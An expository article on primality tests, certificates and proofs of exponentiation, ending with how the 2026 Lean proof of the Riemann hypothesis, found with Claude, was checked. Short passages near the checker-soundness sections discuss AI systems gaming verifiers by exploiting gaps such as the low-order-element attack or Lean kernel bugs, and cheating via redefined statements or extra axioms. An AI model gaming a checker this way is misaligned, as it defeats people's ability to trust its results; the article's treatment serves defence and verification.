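The same reasoning applies to AKS. Agrawal and colleagues call it trivial that their algorithm accepts every prime, and put nearly all their effort into showing that it accepts nothing else. But the trivial half also implies that every number greater than 1 that AKS rejects has a proper divisor. Jalali and Ježil (2025), in *Feasibility of Primality in Bounded Arithmetic*, point out that a proof of this half in PV_1 would yield a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. They prove the full correctness of AKS in a stronger theory, T_2^count, which can count the elements of large definable sets. The trivial half can be proved in just S^1_2 with a version of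 Fermat's theorem for polynomials added as an axiom. They report that applying the witnessing theorem to that proof seems to give only trivial reductions for factoring.

It would be wrong to conclude that weak theories can never prove that factors exist. S^1_2 proves that every number greater than 1 has a prime factorisation. Ježil (2025), in *Prime Factorization in Models of PV1*, gives the argument: write x as a product of as many numbers greater than 1 as possible. Each of them must be prime, since otherwise one could split it and get a longer product. Buss's theorem extracts no algorithm here, because "y is prime" is a claim about all smaller numbers and does not have the form that the theorem requires. (Herman and Soltys write that a proof of unique factorisation in V^1 would give a factoring algorithm, which overlooks this restriction.)

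PV_1 cannot prove that a longest product exists unless NP problems have polynomial-size circuits. Ježil proves that if factoring is hard, PV_1 also cannot prove that every number has a prime divisor, even with an additional axiom scheme called sharply bounded choice. Here, "hard" means that no family of polynomial-size Boolean circuits can factor a constant fraction of all products of two n-bit primes.

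His proof uses another witnessing theorem, by Krajíček, Pudlák and Takeuti. If PV_1 could prove the statement, a polynomial-time "student" could find a prime divisor of x by proposing candidates to a "teacher", who answers each wrong one with a counterexample. The student would have to succeed within a fixed number of rounds c. Ježil lets x be a product of 2^c different primes and has the teacher reveal as little as possible by splitting a composite proposal into two factors with equally many primes. By the last round, every number the student can assemble from the answers still has at least two prime factors, so to name a single prime, the student must at some point have separated two primes without help. Hiding an unknown product pq among known primes therefore turns the student into an algorithm that factors pq with constant probability.

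Krajíček and Pudlák (1995), in *Some consequences of cryptographical conjectures for S^1_2 and EF*, reached a related conclusion about propositional logic. They extended Extended Frege, a standard proof system, with axioms stating that particular primes are not composite. A proof system has feasible interpolation if any short proof that two sets of strings are disjoint can be turned into a small circuit that tells them apart. The extended system does not have this property unless polynomial-size circuits can factor and compute discrete logarithms.

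Witnessing theorems can also produce new algorithms. In *Integer factoring and modular square roots*, Jeřábek (2012) considers the task of finding either a proper factor of an odd number N or a square root of A modulo N, where A has Jacobi symbol (A/N) = 1. One of the two always exists, because if N is prime, the symbol 1 means that A is a square modulo N. From a proof of quadratic reciprocity in a suitable theory, he deduced that the task belongs to PPA, a class of search problems in which a parity argument guarantees a solution. If N is not a prime power, a random A has symbol 1 without being a square at least a quarter of the time, and then the answer must be a factor. Factoring therefore has a randomised reduction to PPA, although no fast algorithm for that class is known.

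### Miller's test and the generalized Riemann hypothesis

The Miller–Rabin test normally uses random bases, which leave a small probability of accepting a composite. Gary Miller's original 1976 version is deterministic and tries every base up to a limit. PrimePages' *Miller's test*, using a constant due to Eric Bach, states that N is prime if it passes for every base a with 1 < a < 2(ln N)². For a hundred-digit number, this means about 106,000 bases.

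For decades this statement depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH). GRH concerns Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are distributed among the possible remainders modulo a given number. Under GRH, every zero of these functions with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. Valiant shows that, for every odd composite N that is not a prime power, the bases for which N passes Miller's test all lie in a set that is closed under multiplication modulo N but omits at least half of the numbers sharing no factor with N. GRH implies that such a set cannot contain every number below Bach's limit.

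In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published a proof of GRH for Dirichlet L-functions, including the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Miller's test with Bach's limit therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption. Lenstra had written that a proof of GRH would solve primality testing "for theoretical purposes", but AKS had already done that in 2002, so the new theorem's contribution is speed. With fast multiplication, Miller's test takes about d^4 steps for a d-digit number, compared with d^6 for the improved AKS. Tests for numbers of special form are faster still. For a number the size of F_24, Bach's limit would require about 270 trillion bases, while Pépin's test needs one.

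The theorem also settles a question that Jeřábek listed as open in 2019. He had shown that factoring belongs to PPA without randomness if GRH holds for certain Dirichlet L-functions, which the theorem proves. Other consequences of "GRH" remain conditional. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, stresses that "GRH" here covers only Dirichlet L-functions. Agrawal and colleagues mention that GRH would imply Artin's conjecture, which could help speed up AKS, but the known proof of that implication needs the hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

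The proof of GRH changes nothing for composite numbers, because a failed Miller–Rabin test never depended on GRH and still usually gives no factor. For primes, relying on Miller's test now means trusting that proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives the length of the formal proof as about 17 million lines. Anyone unwilling to rely on it can use AKS or ask for a Pratt certificate.

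## How can the result be checked without repeating the whole test?

Someone who receives only the base and the final residue from Pépin's test has to repeat every squaring to check the result, which takes nearly 17 million squarings for F_24. A prover can make checking easier by supplying more information. Mathematicians and volunteers have found several ways to do this, which catch different kinds of error.

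### How the residue of F_24 was secured

Crandall and colleagues had good reason to be careful, because one of them, Ernst Mayer, had completed a flawed test of F_24 in February 1999 after about eight months of computing. Jason Papadopoulos, who was then an eighth of the way through a separate run, compared early residues with him, and the residues differed from around the 150,000th squaring. A thunderstorm had cut the power, and Mayer's program had restarted from a save file corrupted by a failed conversion between number formats. Mayer's run correctly found F_24 composite but didn't prove it, because more than 16 million of its squarings built on a wrong number.

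Mayer started again with a corrected program. He and Papadopoulos ran different programs on different kinds of machine, and now frequently compared the last 64 bits of their residues. The two runs ended on 27 and 31 August 1999 with the same final residue.

Both programs used floating-point arithmetic, which is fast but inexact. They split each number into about a million pieces, multiplied with a fast Fourier transform, and rounded every output to the nearest whole number. If an output is off by more than 0.5 before rounding, the result is wrong. The average error in Mayer's run was about 0.0004, so such a large error is very unlikely, but this is a statistical estimate and not a proof.

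The team therefore added a third check in exact integer arithmetic. Each squaring took about five seconds, compared with 0.85 for Mayer's program, so one machine would have needed years. But the fast runs had stored intermediate residues. A slower machine could start from one stored residue, do the squarings up to the next, and check that the results matched. Between five and ten machines worked on different stretches at the same time and finished about a month after the fast runs.

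If every stretch checks out, the final residue must be correct, no matter who supplied the stored residues or why. The stored residues, together with this procedure, therefore form a certificate. The person who repeated the test in 2018 published 35 of them, spaced 479,349 squarings apart. One processor core can check a stretch in about two days, so 35 cores can check them all in about two days, compared with about 70 days on a single core. The total computation stays the same, however, and the certificate, previously empty, now contains 35 numbers of up to five million digits each.

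Crandall and colleagues also printed three short remainders of the final residue so that future runs could be compared with theirs. The remainder on division by 2^36 is 60,450,279,532. It would be 0 if F_24 were prime, because the residue would then be 2^(2^24). Comparing these remainders would reveal a faulty rerun immediately, but they don't help anyone who has not done the squarings.

### Running every test twice

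Volunteer projects face the same problem on a much larger scale. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), founded in 1996, tests Mersenne numbers, and PrimeGrid tests Proth numbers and several other kinds. Volunteers run the tests on their own computers and send in the results. The projects worry most about faults that make a prime look composite.

For almost 25 years, GIMPS checked each result by repeating the test on another computer and comparing the last 64 bits of the two final remainders. If they differed, it ran the test again until two results matched. Two unrelated wrong remainders would have a 1 in 2^64 chance of matching. According to GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy*, about 1.5% of tests that reported no serious error were wrong, as were roughly half of those that reported one. The second test usually came about eight years after the first.

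*Proth Primes* (2026), a status page kept by a volunteer who uses the name stream, gives similar figures for Proth numbers. In older searches that accepted a single result for each number, 1–2% of the results were wrong. In searches that skipped the second test only for computers with a good record, about 0.1% were wrong, because a reliable computer can start to overheat at any time. In 2024, volunteers retested a range of smaller Proth numbers and found 27 primes missing from the earlier results.

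Two matching results can also both be wrong. Most popular testing programs use the same library to multiply large numbers, and stream reports a few cases in which a bug in that library could give two similar computers the same wrong remainder. GIMPS guards against this by shifting the starting value by a random number of bits, so the two computers work on different data even when they test the same number.

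### Gerbicz's check

In August 2017 Robert Gerbicz proposed a way for a program to find its own errors at very little cost. To test N = k·2^n + 1, the program computes x = a^k and squares it n − 1 times. Write u_t for the remainder after t squarings. The program keeps a running product of every L-th remainder:

d_j = u_0 · u_L · u_(2L) · … · u_(jL) (mod N).

Squaring d_j another L times moves every factor on to the next one in the list, which gives u_L · u_(2L) · … · u_((j+1)L). Only u_0 is missing from d_(j+1), so

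d_(j+1) ≡ u_0 · d_j^(2^L) (mod N).

The program can also get d_(j+1) by multiplying d_j by the newest remainder. If the two results differ, something has gone wrong.

For example, with N = 57, x = 5 and L = 2, the remainders after 0, 2 and 4 squarings are 5, 55 and 16, and their product leaves a remainder of 11 on division by 57. For the comparison, 5 · 55 leaves 47. Squaring that twice gives 43 and then 25, and 5 · 25 also leaves 11. If a fault had changed the 55 to 54, the next stored remainder would have been 24, and the two results would have been 39 and 45.

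Prime-Wiki's *Gerbicz error checking* describes the original version, in which L is 2,000 and the program makes the comparison only once every L² = 4 million squarings. This adds about 0.1% to the running time. If the comparison fails, the program returns to the last verified remainder. GIMPS puts the reliability of results protected this way above 99.999%.

However, the volunteer's own computer makes the comparison. The project still receives only a remainder, which a volunteer could make up. For this reason, and because programs can have bugs, GIMPS kept its second tests when it adopted Gerbicz's check.

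The blog post *On the Gerbicz error check* explains how to turn the check into evidence for someone else. Bob sends Alice the stored remainders. Alice multiplies all but the last, squares the product L times, and checks that the result equals the product of all but the first. This works if Bob's errors are accidental, but a dishonest Bob can choose numbers that pass the check. In the example, he could send 5, 1 and 55 instead of 5, 55 and 16. Alice would find that (5 · 1)^4 equals 1 · 55 modulo 57, and accept 55 as the final remainder.

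Alice can prevent this by giving each step a random weight after Bob has sent his numbers, so he cannot prepare for the weights. She uses each weight as an exponent. With weights 1 and 2 for the two steps, she compares 1^1 · 55^2 ≡ 4 with (5^1 · 1^2)^4 ≡ 55. She rejects Bob's numbers because the two values differ.

### Pietrzak's proof of exponentiation

Sending all the stored remainders for a record-sized number means transferring several gigabytes of data, according to *An Efficient Modular Exponentiation Proof Scheme* (Li and Gallot, 2022). A **proof of exponentiation**, a short proof that a long chain of squarings modulo N was computed correctly, requires much less data.

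The version that the prime searches use comes from the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak. He developed it for verifiable delay functions, which take a set number of sequential steps to compute but produce results that are quick to check. *Theory and Applications of Verifiable Delay Functions* (Hoffmann, 2025) lists timestamping and public sources of randomness among their uses.

Write (x, y, T) for the claim that squaring x T times modulo N gives y, and suppose for simplicity that T is a power of 2. The protocol replaces this claim with one about half as many squarings:

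1. The prover sends the midpoint v, the remainder after T/2 squarings. The claim now has two parts: T/2 squarings take x to v, and T/2 squarings take v to y.
2. The checker picks a random number r, called the challenge.
3. Both compute x′ = x^r · v and y′ = v^r · y, which merges the two parts.
4. The prover must now prove the claim (x′, y′, T/2).

If the original claim is true and the prover is honest, T/2 squarings take x^r to v^r and v to y, so they also take x′ to y′. The prover and checker repeat the process until only one squaring is left, and the checker does that one directly.

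The claim (5, 16, 4) modulo 57 means that four squarings take 5 to 16. The midpoint is 55. If the challenge is 3, then x′ = 5^3 · 55 ≡ 35 and y′ = 55^3 · 16 ≡ 43, so the new claim is (35, 43, 2), which is true because 35^4 ≡ 43. In the next round, the prover sends the new midpoint, 35^2 ≡ 28. If the challenge is 2, the merged numbers are 35^2 · 28 ≡ 43 and 28^2 · 43 ≡ 25. The checker squares 43, gets 25 and accepts.

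The protocol isn't useful for a test of only four squarings, but the number of rounds grows very slowly, and 25 rounds are enough for 31 million squarings. The prover stores a few thousand remainders during the test so that computing the midpoints takes little extra work.

The two parties don't need to exchange messages. The prover can calculate each challenge by applying a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, to everything in the proof so far. The checker can repeat that calculation, so the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later.

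### Why a false claim usually stays false

Suppose the prover makes a false claim. The midpoint v may be wrong too, so let α be the factor by which it differs from the true midpoint. Let β be the factor by which y differs from what T/2 squarings of v really give. Working through step 3 shows that the merged claim is true only if

α^r · β ≡ 1 (mod N).

If α has order d, then at most one of every d consecutive values of r satisfies this. When d is very large, the prover has practically no chance of turning a false claim into a true one.

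The check is vulnerable to factors of small order, such as −1, which has order 2 modulo any N larger than 2. If α and β are both −1, the condition holds for every odd r, which is half of all challenges.

Pietrzak's original setting avoids this problem by using groups that have no elements of small order. Primality testing doesn't allow this choice, because the number being tested determines the group. If N is prime, the nonzero remainders modulo N form a group of known order N − 1. For a Proth number this order is k·2^n, so elements of small order are easy to construct.

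*Certifying Giant Nonprimes* (Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues, 2023) shows how a dishonest volunteer could use this to pass off a Proth prime as composite. The prime 41 = 5·2^3 + 1 provides a small example. With base 3, x is 3^5 ≡ 38 modulo 41, and squaring it twice gives 9 and then 40, which is −1 modulo 41. The volunteer claims that the final result is 1, which would make 41 composite, and sends −9 ≡ 32 as the midpoint instead of 9.

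If the challenge is 3, the merged numbers are 38^3 · 32 ≡ 38 and 32^3 · 1 ≡ 9. The checker squares 38, gets 9 and accepts the false proof. If the challenge is 2, the merged numbers are 1 and 40, and the checker rejects the proof because 1 squared is 1, not 40.

In a longer proof, a volunteer who gets an even challenge can try again in the next round, so the false proof fails only if every challenge is even. For a Proth prime with exponent n, the probability of that is about 1/(n − 1), or 1 in 31 million for the largest Proth prime known when the paper appeared.

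The volunteer saves no work by cheating, because finding the midpoints still takes all the squarings. Cheating is useful only to someone who wants to hide a prime from the project. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that such cheating could delay the discovery of a giant prime by years.

### Accidents and dishonest provers

GIMPS and PrimeGrid knew about the weakness. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the proofs then in use as more or less a checksum, meant to catch errors such as hardware faults. PrimeGrid had also added a test of the claimed residue. If the residue is written as −μ, so that μ = 1 means the number is prime, the test checked whether μ^(k·2^64) ≡ 1. This detects the simple trick with −1.

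This extra test makes accidental errors even less of a concern. If N is prime, k·2^64 of the nonzero remainders count as low-order elements in this sense. For the prime 10223·2^31172165 + 1, that number has 24 digits, while the number of possible remainders has more than nine million digits, so a random fault will essentially never produce a low-order element.

A dishonest prover can deliberately pick an error whose order is just large enough to pass PrimeGrid's test, then reduce the order a little in each round. The probability that a round removes ℓ factors of 2 from the order is at most about 1 in 2^ℓ. Removing 64 factors over 25 rounds takes an average of only about 2.6 per round, which succeeds about once in six tries. A prover who calculates the challenges with a hash function can retry each round in private until a favorable challenge comes up. Retries make it easy to get 25 lucky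 rounds in a row, which would be nearly impossible with only one attempt per round.

The same proof file can be excellent evidence from one source and poor evidence from another. If the prover is honest, the file's reliability depends on how rare the errors are that the check would miss. A dishonest prover can search for such errors, so reliability then depends on how hard they are to find.

### A proof that a dishonest prover cannot fake

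Hoffmann and colleagues repair the protocol for claims that a Proth number N is composite. They observe that the checker knows in advance what error a false claim would contain. If N were prime, the correct residue would be −1, so a claimed residue of −μ would be wrong by a factor of exactly μ. The checker can examine μ before deciding how to proceed.

The checker first confirms that the base has Jacobi symbol −1, as the test requires. What follows depends on the order of μ. With the security level in the paper's example, the cases are:

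- If μ^k ≡ 1, the order of μ is odd and divides k. The checker can then test the claim with a short calculation of its own and needs no proof from the prover.
- If μ^(k·2^2000) is not 1, then for a prime N the order of μ would contain more than 2,000 factors of 2. To fake a proof, the prover would have to remove at least 80 of them in a single round. Pietrzak's protocol is therefore safe to use.
- In the remaining case, the prover uses Pietrzak's protocol to prove the remainder y that occurs 2,000 squarings before the end, and the checker does the last 2,000 squarings. If N is prime, the only way to arrive at −μ is to start from a wrong y. The error in y must then have an order with at least 2,000 factors of 2, which again makes a fake practically impossible.

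If the checker chooses the challenges itself, the probability that it accepts a prime as composite is at most about 1 in 10^22, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. If the prover calculates the challenges with a hash function, the bound grows with the number of attempts the prover makes, and the proof of soundness treats the hash function as perfectly random.

This guarantee covers only what the project needs. For a composite N, a prover might get a wrong residue accepted, but the conclusion that N is composite would still be true.

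The paper gives the following costs for a number the size of 10223·2^31172165 + 1. (Because this number is prime, it cannot have an honest proof of compositeness. It serves only as an example of scale.)

| Method | Prover's extra multiplications | Checker's multiplications | Proof size | Sound if N is prime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the test | 0 | 31,172,165 | none | yes |
| Pietrzak's protocol alone | 11,168 | about 6,000 | 98 MB | no |
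| Protocol of Hoffmann and colleagues | 13,188 | 10,046 | 102 MB | yes |
| Pietrzak's protocol with 80 parallel repetitions | 893,312 | 318,800 | 8,160 MB | yes |

Checking a result with the new protocol takes about one three-thousandth of the work of repeating the test. The protocol requires only slightly more work than the version without protection against a dishonest prover, but the prover needs about 20 GB of storage while running the test.

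The method can show that a Proth number is composite, but not that it is prime. The checker has to rule out only the residue −1 to show that the number is composite, but would have to rule out every other residue to show that it is prime. Hoffmann and colleagues leave finding a short proof of that kind as an open problem. This limitation matters less in practice because primes are so rare that the projects can repeat the whole test for each one. When a volunteer's computer reported in October 2024 that 2^136279841 − 1 was probably prime, GIMPS had it tested again with several programs on different hardware, which took until 19 October.

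### What the projects use now

GIMPS introduced proofs based on Pietrzak's protocol in 2020. It now uses a form of Fermat's test for the first run, and checking the proof takes less than 0.5% of the work of a second run. In April 2021 it stopped assigning the older Lucas–Lehmer test for first runs, but clearing the backlog of second tests from earlier years will take longer.

PrimeGrid also uses fast proofs for all 22 of its searches that test numbers for primality, "so no double check is necessary", according to its front page on 20 November 2026. In some of these searches, the calculation isn't just repeated squaring. Li and Gallot extended the method to these cases and report that it immediately doubled PrimeGrid's throughput for one family of numbers. Their proof of soundness assumes that elements of small order are hard to find, which is false if taken literally, because −1 always has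 order 2.

GIMPS's claim that its proofs "cannot be faked" is too strong for the plain protocol, given the attack by Hoffmann and colleagues, who include GIMPS in their warning. GIMPS cannot simply adopt their repair, because it works for Proth numbers but not for Mersenne numbers. The proofs are still a great improvement for a project whose main problem is overheating hardware, and there is no sign that anyone has used the weakness to hide a prime.

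A checker for an AI system's mathematical claims should be sound against every possible prover, not just protect against accidents. If developers train a system by rewarding it whenever a checker accepts its answer, the training favours any answer the checker accepts, including one that exploits a gap like the one at −1. This can happen without the system intending to deceive, and the resulting errors are not like random hardware faults.

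## What did the machine check of the Riemann hypothesis proof establish?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, but no paper. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared the proof correct. Nobody could have read it by then, so they relied on programs that had checked every step. Anyone with a large enough computer can run those programs again.

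Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and a standard construction extends ζ to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can differ from its expected value. If they all have real part 1/2, the difference is about as small as it could be, roughly √x. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

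*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, explains that the proof first shows that certain weighted sums over the primes up to x barely exceed √x throughout certain long ranges of x. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would push the sums above that limit, so there can be no such zero. Because the nontrivial zeros lie symmetrically about the line with real part 1/2, there can be none to the left of it either.

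Nobody knows how long a complete proof in prose would be. Alpöge wrote in a footnote to his note that his attempt to produce one with Claude had passed 250,000 pages, and many people took the figure seriously. A few days later he apologised and said it was a joke. According to 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, the pages existed but were far too long-winded to serve as a proof. The first theorem opened by explaining how real numbers are ordered. Some readers thought he was withdrawing the result, so he posted again. According to 凤凰网科技's *Claude研究黎曼猜想引争议，数学家澄清“25万页证明”是玩笑且未撤回结论* (2026), he clarified that the word "garbage" referred to the untidy code and said that the proof stands.

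The longest published prose account is a draft guide by Rubinstein, which was 265 pages long on 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright.

A proof's format affects how it can be checked. Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a second proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Experts have to read such a draft line by line, whereas Alpöge's proof was ready for a program to check. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that mathematicians were still working through Masullo's draft on 24 November.

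### How Lean checks a proof

A **formal proof** is written out so fully that a program can check every step against fixed logical rules. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 for writing such proofs. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines. Alpöge's release is about seven times as long as Mathlib.

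People and AI systems usually write Lean code as a mixture of statements and short commands, such as an instruction to simplify an equation. Lean expands these commands into complete proofs in a much more basic language. A small program called the **kernel** then checks the expanded proofs. An error in the expansion may produce a proof that the kernel rejects, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

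In the basic language, every expression has a type. For example, the number 5 has the type "whole number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement.

Once Fermat's little theorem is in the library, it behaves in Lean like a function with four inputs: a number p, a number a, a proof that p is prime and a proof that p does not divide a. Its output is a proof that a^(p−1) ≡ 1 (mod p). To prove that 3^40 ≡ 1 (mod 41), someone can supply 41, 3 and the two proofs. The kernel substitutes 41 for p and 3 for a, then checks that the proofs have the types "41 is prime" and "41 does not divide 3". A proof that 43 is prime would have the wrong type, so the kernel would reject the whole expression.

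The kernel also has to calculate, because the exponent is 41 − 1 in the theorem and 40 in the claim. It treats two expressions as equal if they reduce to the same result. So a formal proof that 641 divides F_5 can consist of little more than the other factor, 6,700,417, because the kernel does the multiplication.

A complete library is a list of definitions and theorems, which Lean users call declarations. Each declaration may use only earlier ones, and the whole list rests on a few axioms. Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, later proofs need only its statement, so a checker can work on many proofs at the same time, just as several computers could check different stretches of the F_24 computation from its stored residues.

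If a correct kernel accepts the last theorem in the list, that theorem follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever found the proof. But Lean code from an AI system raises questions that the kernel cannot answer alone. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four of them eight days before Alpöge's release on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

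1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

### Reading the statement

No program can compare a formal statement with what mathematicians mean, so somebody has to read it. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that a^n + b^n ≠ c^n for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because writing down a statement does not require a proof.

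People would soon notice this mistake, because the kernel would reject every attempted proof. A misstatement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the code covered only exponents divisible by 4, the kernel would accept a proof of the wrong statement, because Fermat settled the exponent 4 and its multiples follow from it.

Some statements are very long. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file with its statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. These include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family and are mostly not yet defined in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

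He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. The proof doesn't rule out a list that allows too many groups, though, because that would make the theorem weaker without making it false.

The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines stating all five theorems in the release, and examines them clause by clause. The hypothesis uses Mathlib's definition, which requires s to have real part 1/2 wherever ζ(s) = 0, except at the negative even numbers and at s = 1. Without the first exception, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0.

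The formal hypothesis also excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the definition that David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) assigns one there. Their construction involves dividing by zero at this point, which Lean defines as giving 0, and the result is a meaningless value of about −0.977. Loeffler's version of the hypothesis did not exclude 1 until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the meaningless value had been 0, the hypothesis without the exclusion would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Because the value is not 0, the exclusion is unnecessary, and the two versions can be proved equivalent in Lean.

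Of the other four theorems, one states the same hypothesis in the release's own words and three concern Dirichlet L-functions. Two of these three cover only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. They must exclude real part 0 because some L-functions have infinitely many zeros there.

Anyone reading these lines also relies on the definitions of terms such as "zeta function". Mathlib contains proofs that its zeta function vanishes at the negative even numbers, and Loeffler and Stoll used their L-functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem that primes occur in every suitable arithmetic progression. A wrong definition would probably have made such proofs impossible.

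The problem hardly arises with Pépin's test, because the formula 2^(2^24) + 1 leaves no doubt about which number the claim concerns.

### Compiling the code and comparing the theorems

Compiling a proof of this size takes a powerful machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in 2026, he tried to compile the 13 million lines on his own computer, which quickly ran out of memory. He refused to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. He had isolated the code from the rest of his system, because compiling Lean code can run other programs, including harmful ones.

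Alpöge's release consists of 175,187 modules, or separate files. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all of them without errors on the day of the release. Compiling them takes 21 hours on a high-end cloud machine, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

Lean can then export the expanded proofs to a single file. For this proof, the file is 61.6 GB, or 7.7 GB compressed. It contains data for a checker to read, not commands for a computer to run. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certificate consists of this file and a checking program, and the 17 million lines of code serve only to produce the file.

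Even then, a theorem with the right name may state the wrong thing, because code can redefine a familiar term so that "RiemannHypothesis" stands for something trivial. Buzzard found that the code accompanying papers OpenAI released in October sometimes stated only an intermediate result. To rule out such mismatches in Alpöge's code, volunteers wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems, with the placeholder "sorry" in place of each proof. Two independent tools compared this file with the exported proof and confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly these statements.

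Another way to cheat would be to assume the conclusion as an extra axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and Sutherland found only the three standard ones. One allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection, and the other two concern when two statements, or two elements of a collection, count as the same.

### What the kernels accepted

Sutherland first reran Lean's own kernel on all 175,187 compiled modules, and it accepted every one. He then ran the exported file through checkers written by other people. One of them, nanoda, accepted the proof after 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads, which are sequences of instructions that a computer runs in parallel. Another, con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.

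A few runs ended without a verdict. An older version of con-leche declined the file because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit in five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. These checkers were incomplete, but that is no reason to doubt their soundness.

On the evening of 20 November two runs were still going. In one, two versions of Lean's own kernel were checking the exported file, which takes much longer because they use a single thread. The other was a full run of Comparator, a tool that compares the statements and then starts several kernels. The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file, which conflicts with Maier's description of both runs as unfinished that morning. By then, however, Comparator had completed a full run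 on a proof of Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors. Volunteers had derived the inequality from Alpöge's theorem, so that run also had to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A shorter proof soon made the question less important. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, published a rewritten version he had produced with colleagues and Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines and proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein ran it through Comparator, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it, including both versions of Lean's own kernel. Sutherland got the same result on other machines.

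The two proofs use slightly different definitions because the shorter one uses a later version of Mathlib, in which some lower-level definitions have changed. Sutherland notes that nobody has formally checked that the versions are equivalent. Artificial Wasteland wrote 32 small theorems about what the clauses of the statements do, and all of them hold in both versions.

### Could all the checkers be wrong?

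Williams writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is a fair description of the remaining risk if we add the possibility of a mistake in the twenty lines that a person has to read, but it leaves open how small the risk is.

In 2026 Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug in the kernel, an error that could let it accept a false statement. One such bug can be enough to "prove" anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. Joachim Breitner, who develops con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few such bugs in earlier years. Then AI models became good at looking for them, and for a short time reports came in about Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

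Some people began to worry that an AI system might exploit a bug in the checker instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had seen no system do this unless told to. But random tests give little protection against a prover that can search for the one input on which the checker fails, as with low-order elements in proofs of exponentiation.

One defence is to use several kernels by different authors. A mistake in nanoda's code is unlikely to occur in Lean's kernel as well, so a false proof would probably have to exploit a different bug in each program. By November a public collection held 36 Lean checkers. According to Jay, volunteers checked the proof with programs written in C#, Rust and Java. Like the double test of F_24, this defence can fail if the programs share an error. All of these checkers implement Lean's logic, so they could all accept the same false proof if that logic allowed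 a contradiction.

A verified checker addresses this. In July 2026 Breitner started working with Claude on a program that would justify each of its own steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The program interpreted every Lean expression as a set, and whenever it found that an expression e had type t, it also had to prove that the set for e was a member of the set for t. It checked a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use, and he gave it up. con-leche instead has a single formal proof, covering every possible input, that the checker cannot accept a proof of a false statement. Wimmer and Noschinski took the same approach when they proved that Pratt's certificates are sound.

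The guarantee assumes that the axioms of set theory are free of contradictions. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. This one is modest for mathematicians, who already rely on set theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with additional axioms about very large sets.

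To accept the result, readers still have to trust the formal proof about con-leche, which another program had to check, along with the compiler, the hardware and the program that compares the statements. They don't need to trust Alpöge, Claude or the 17 million lines of code.

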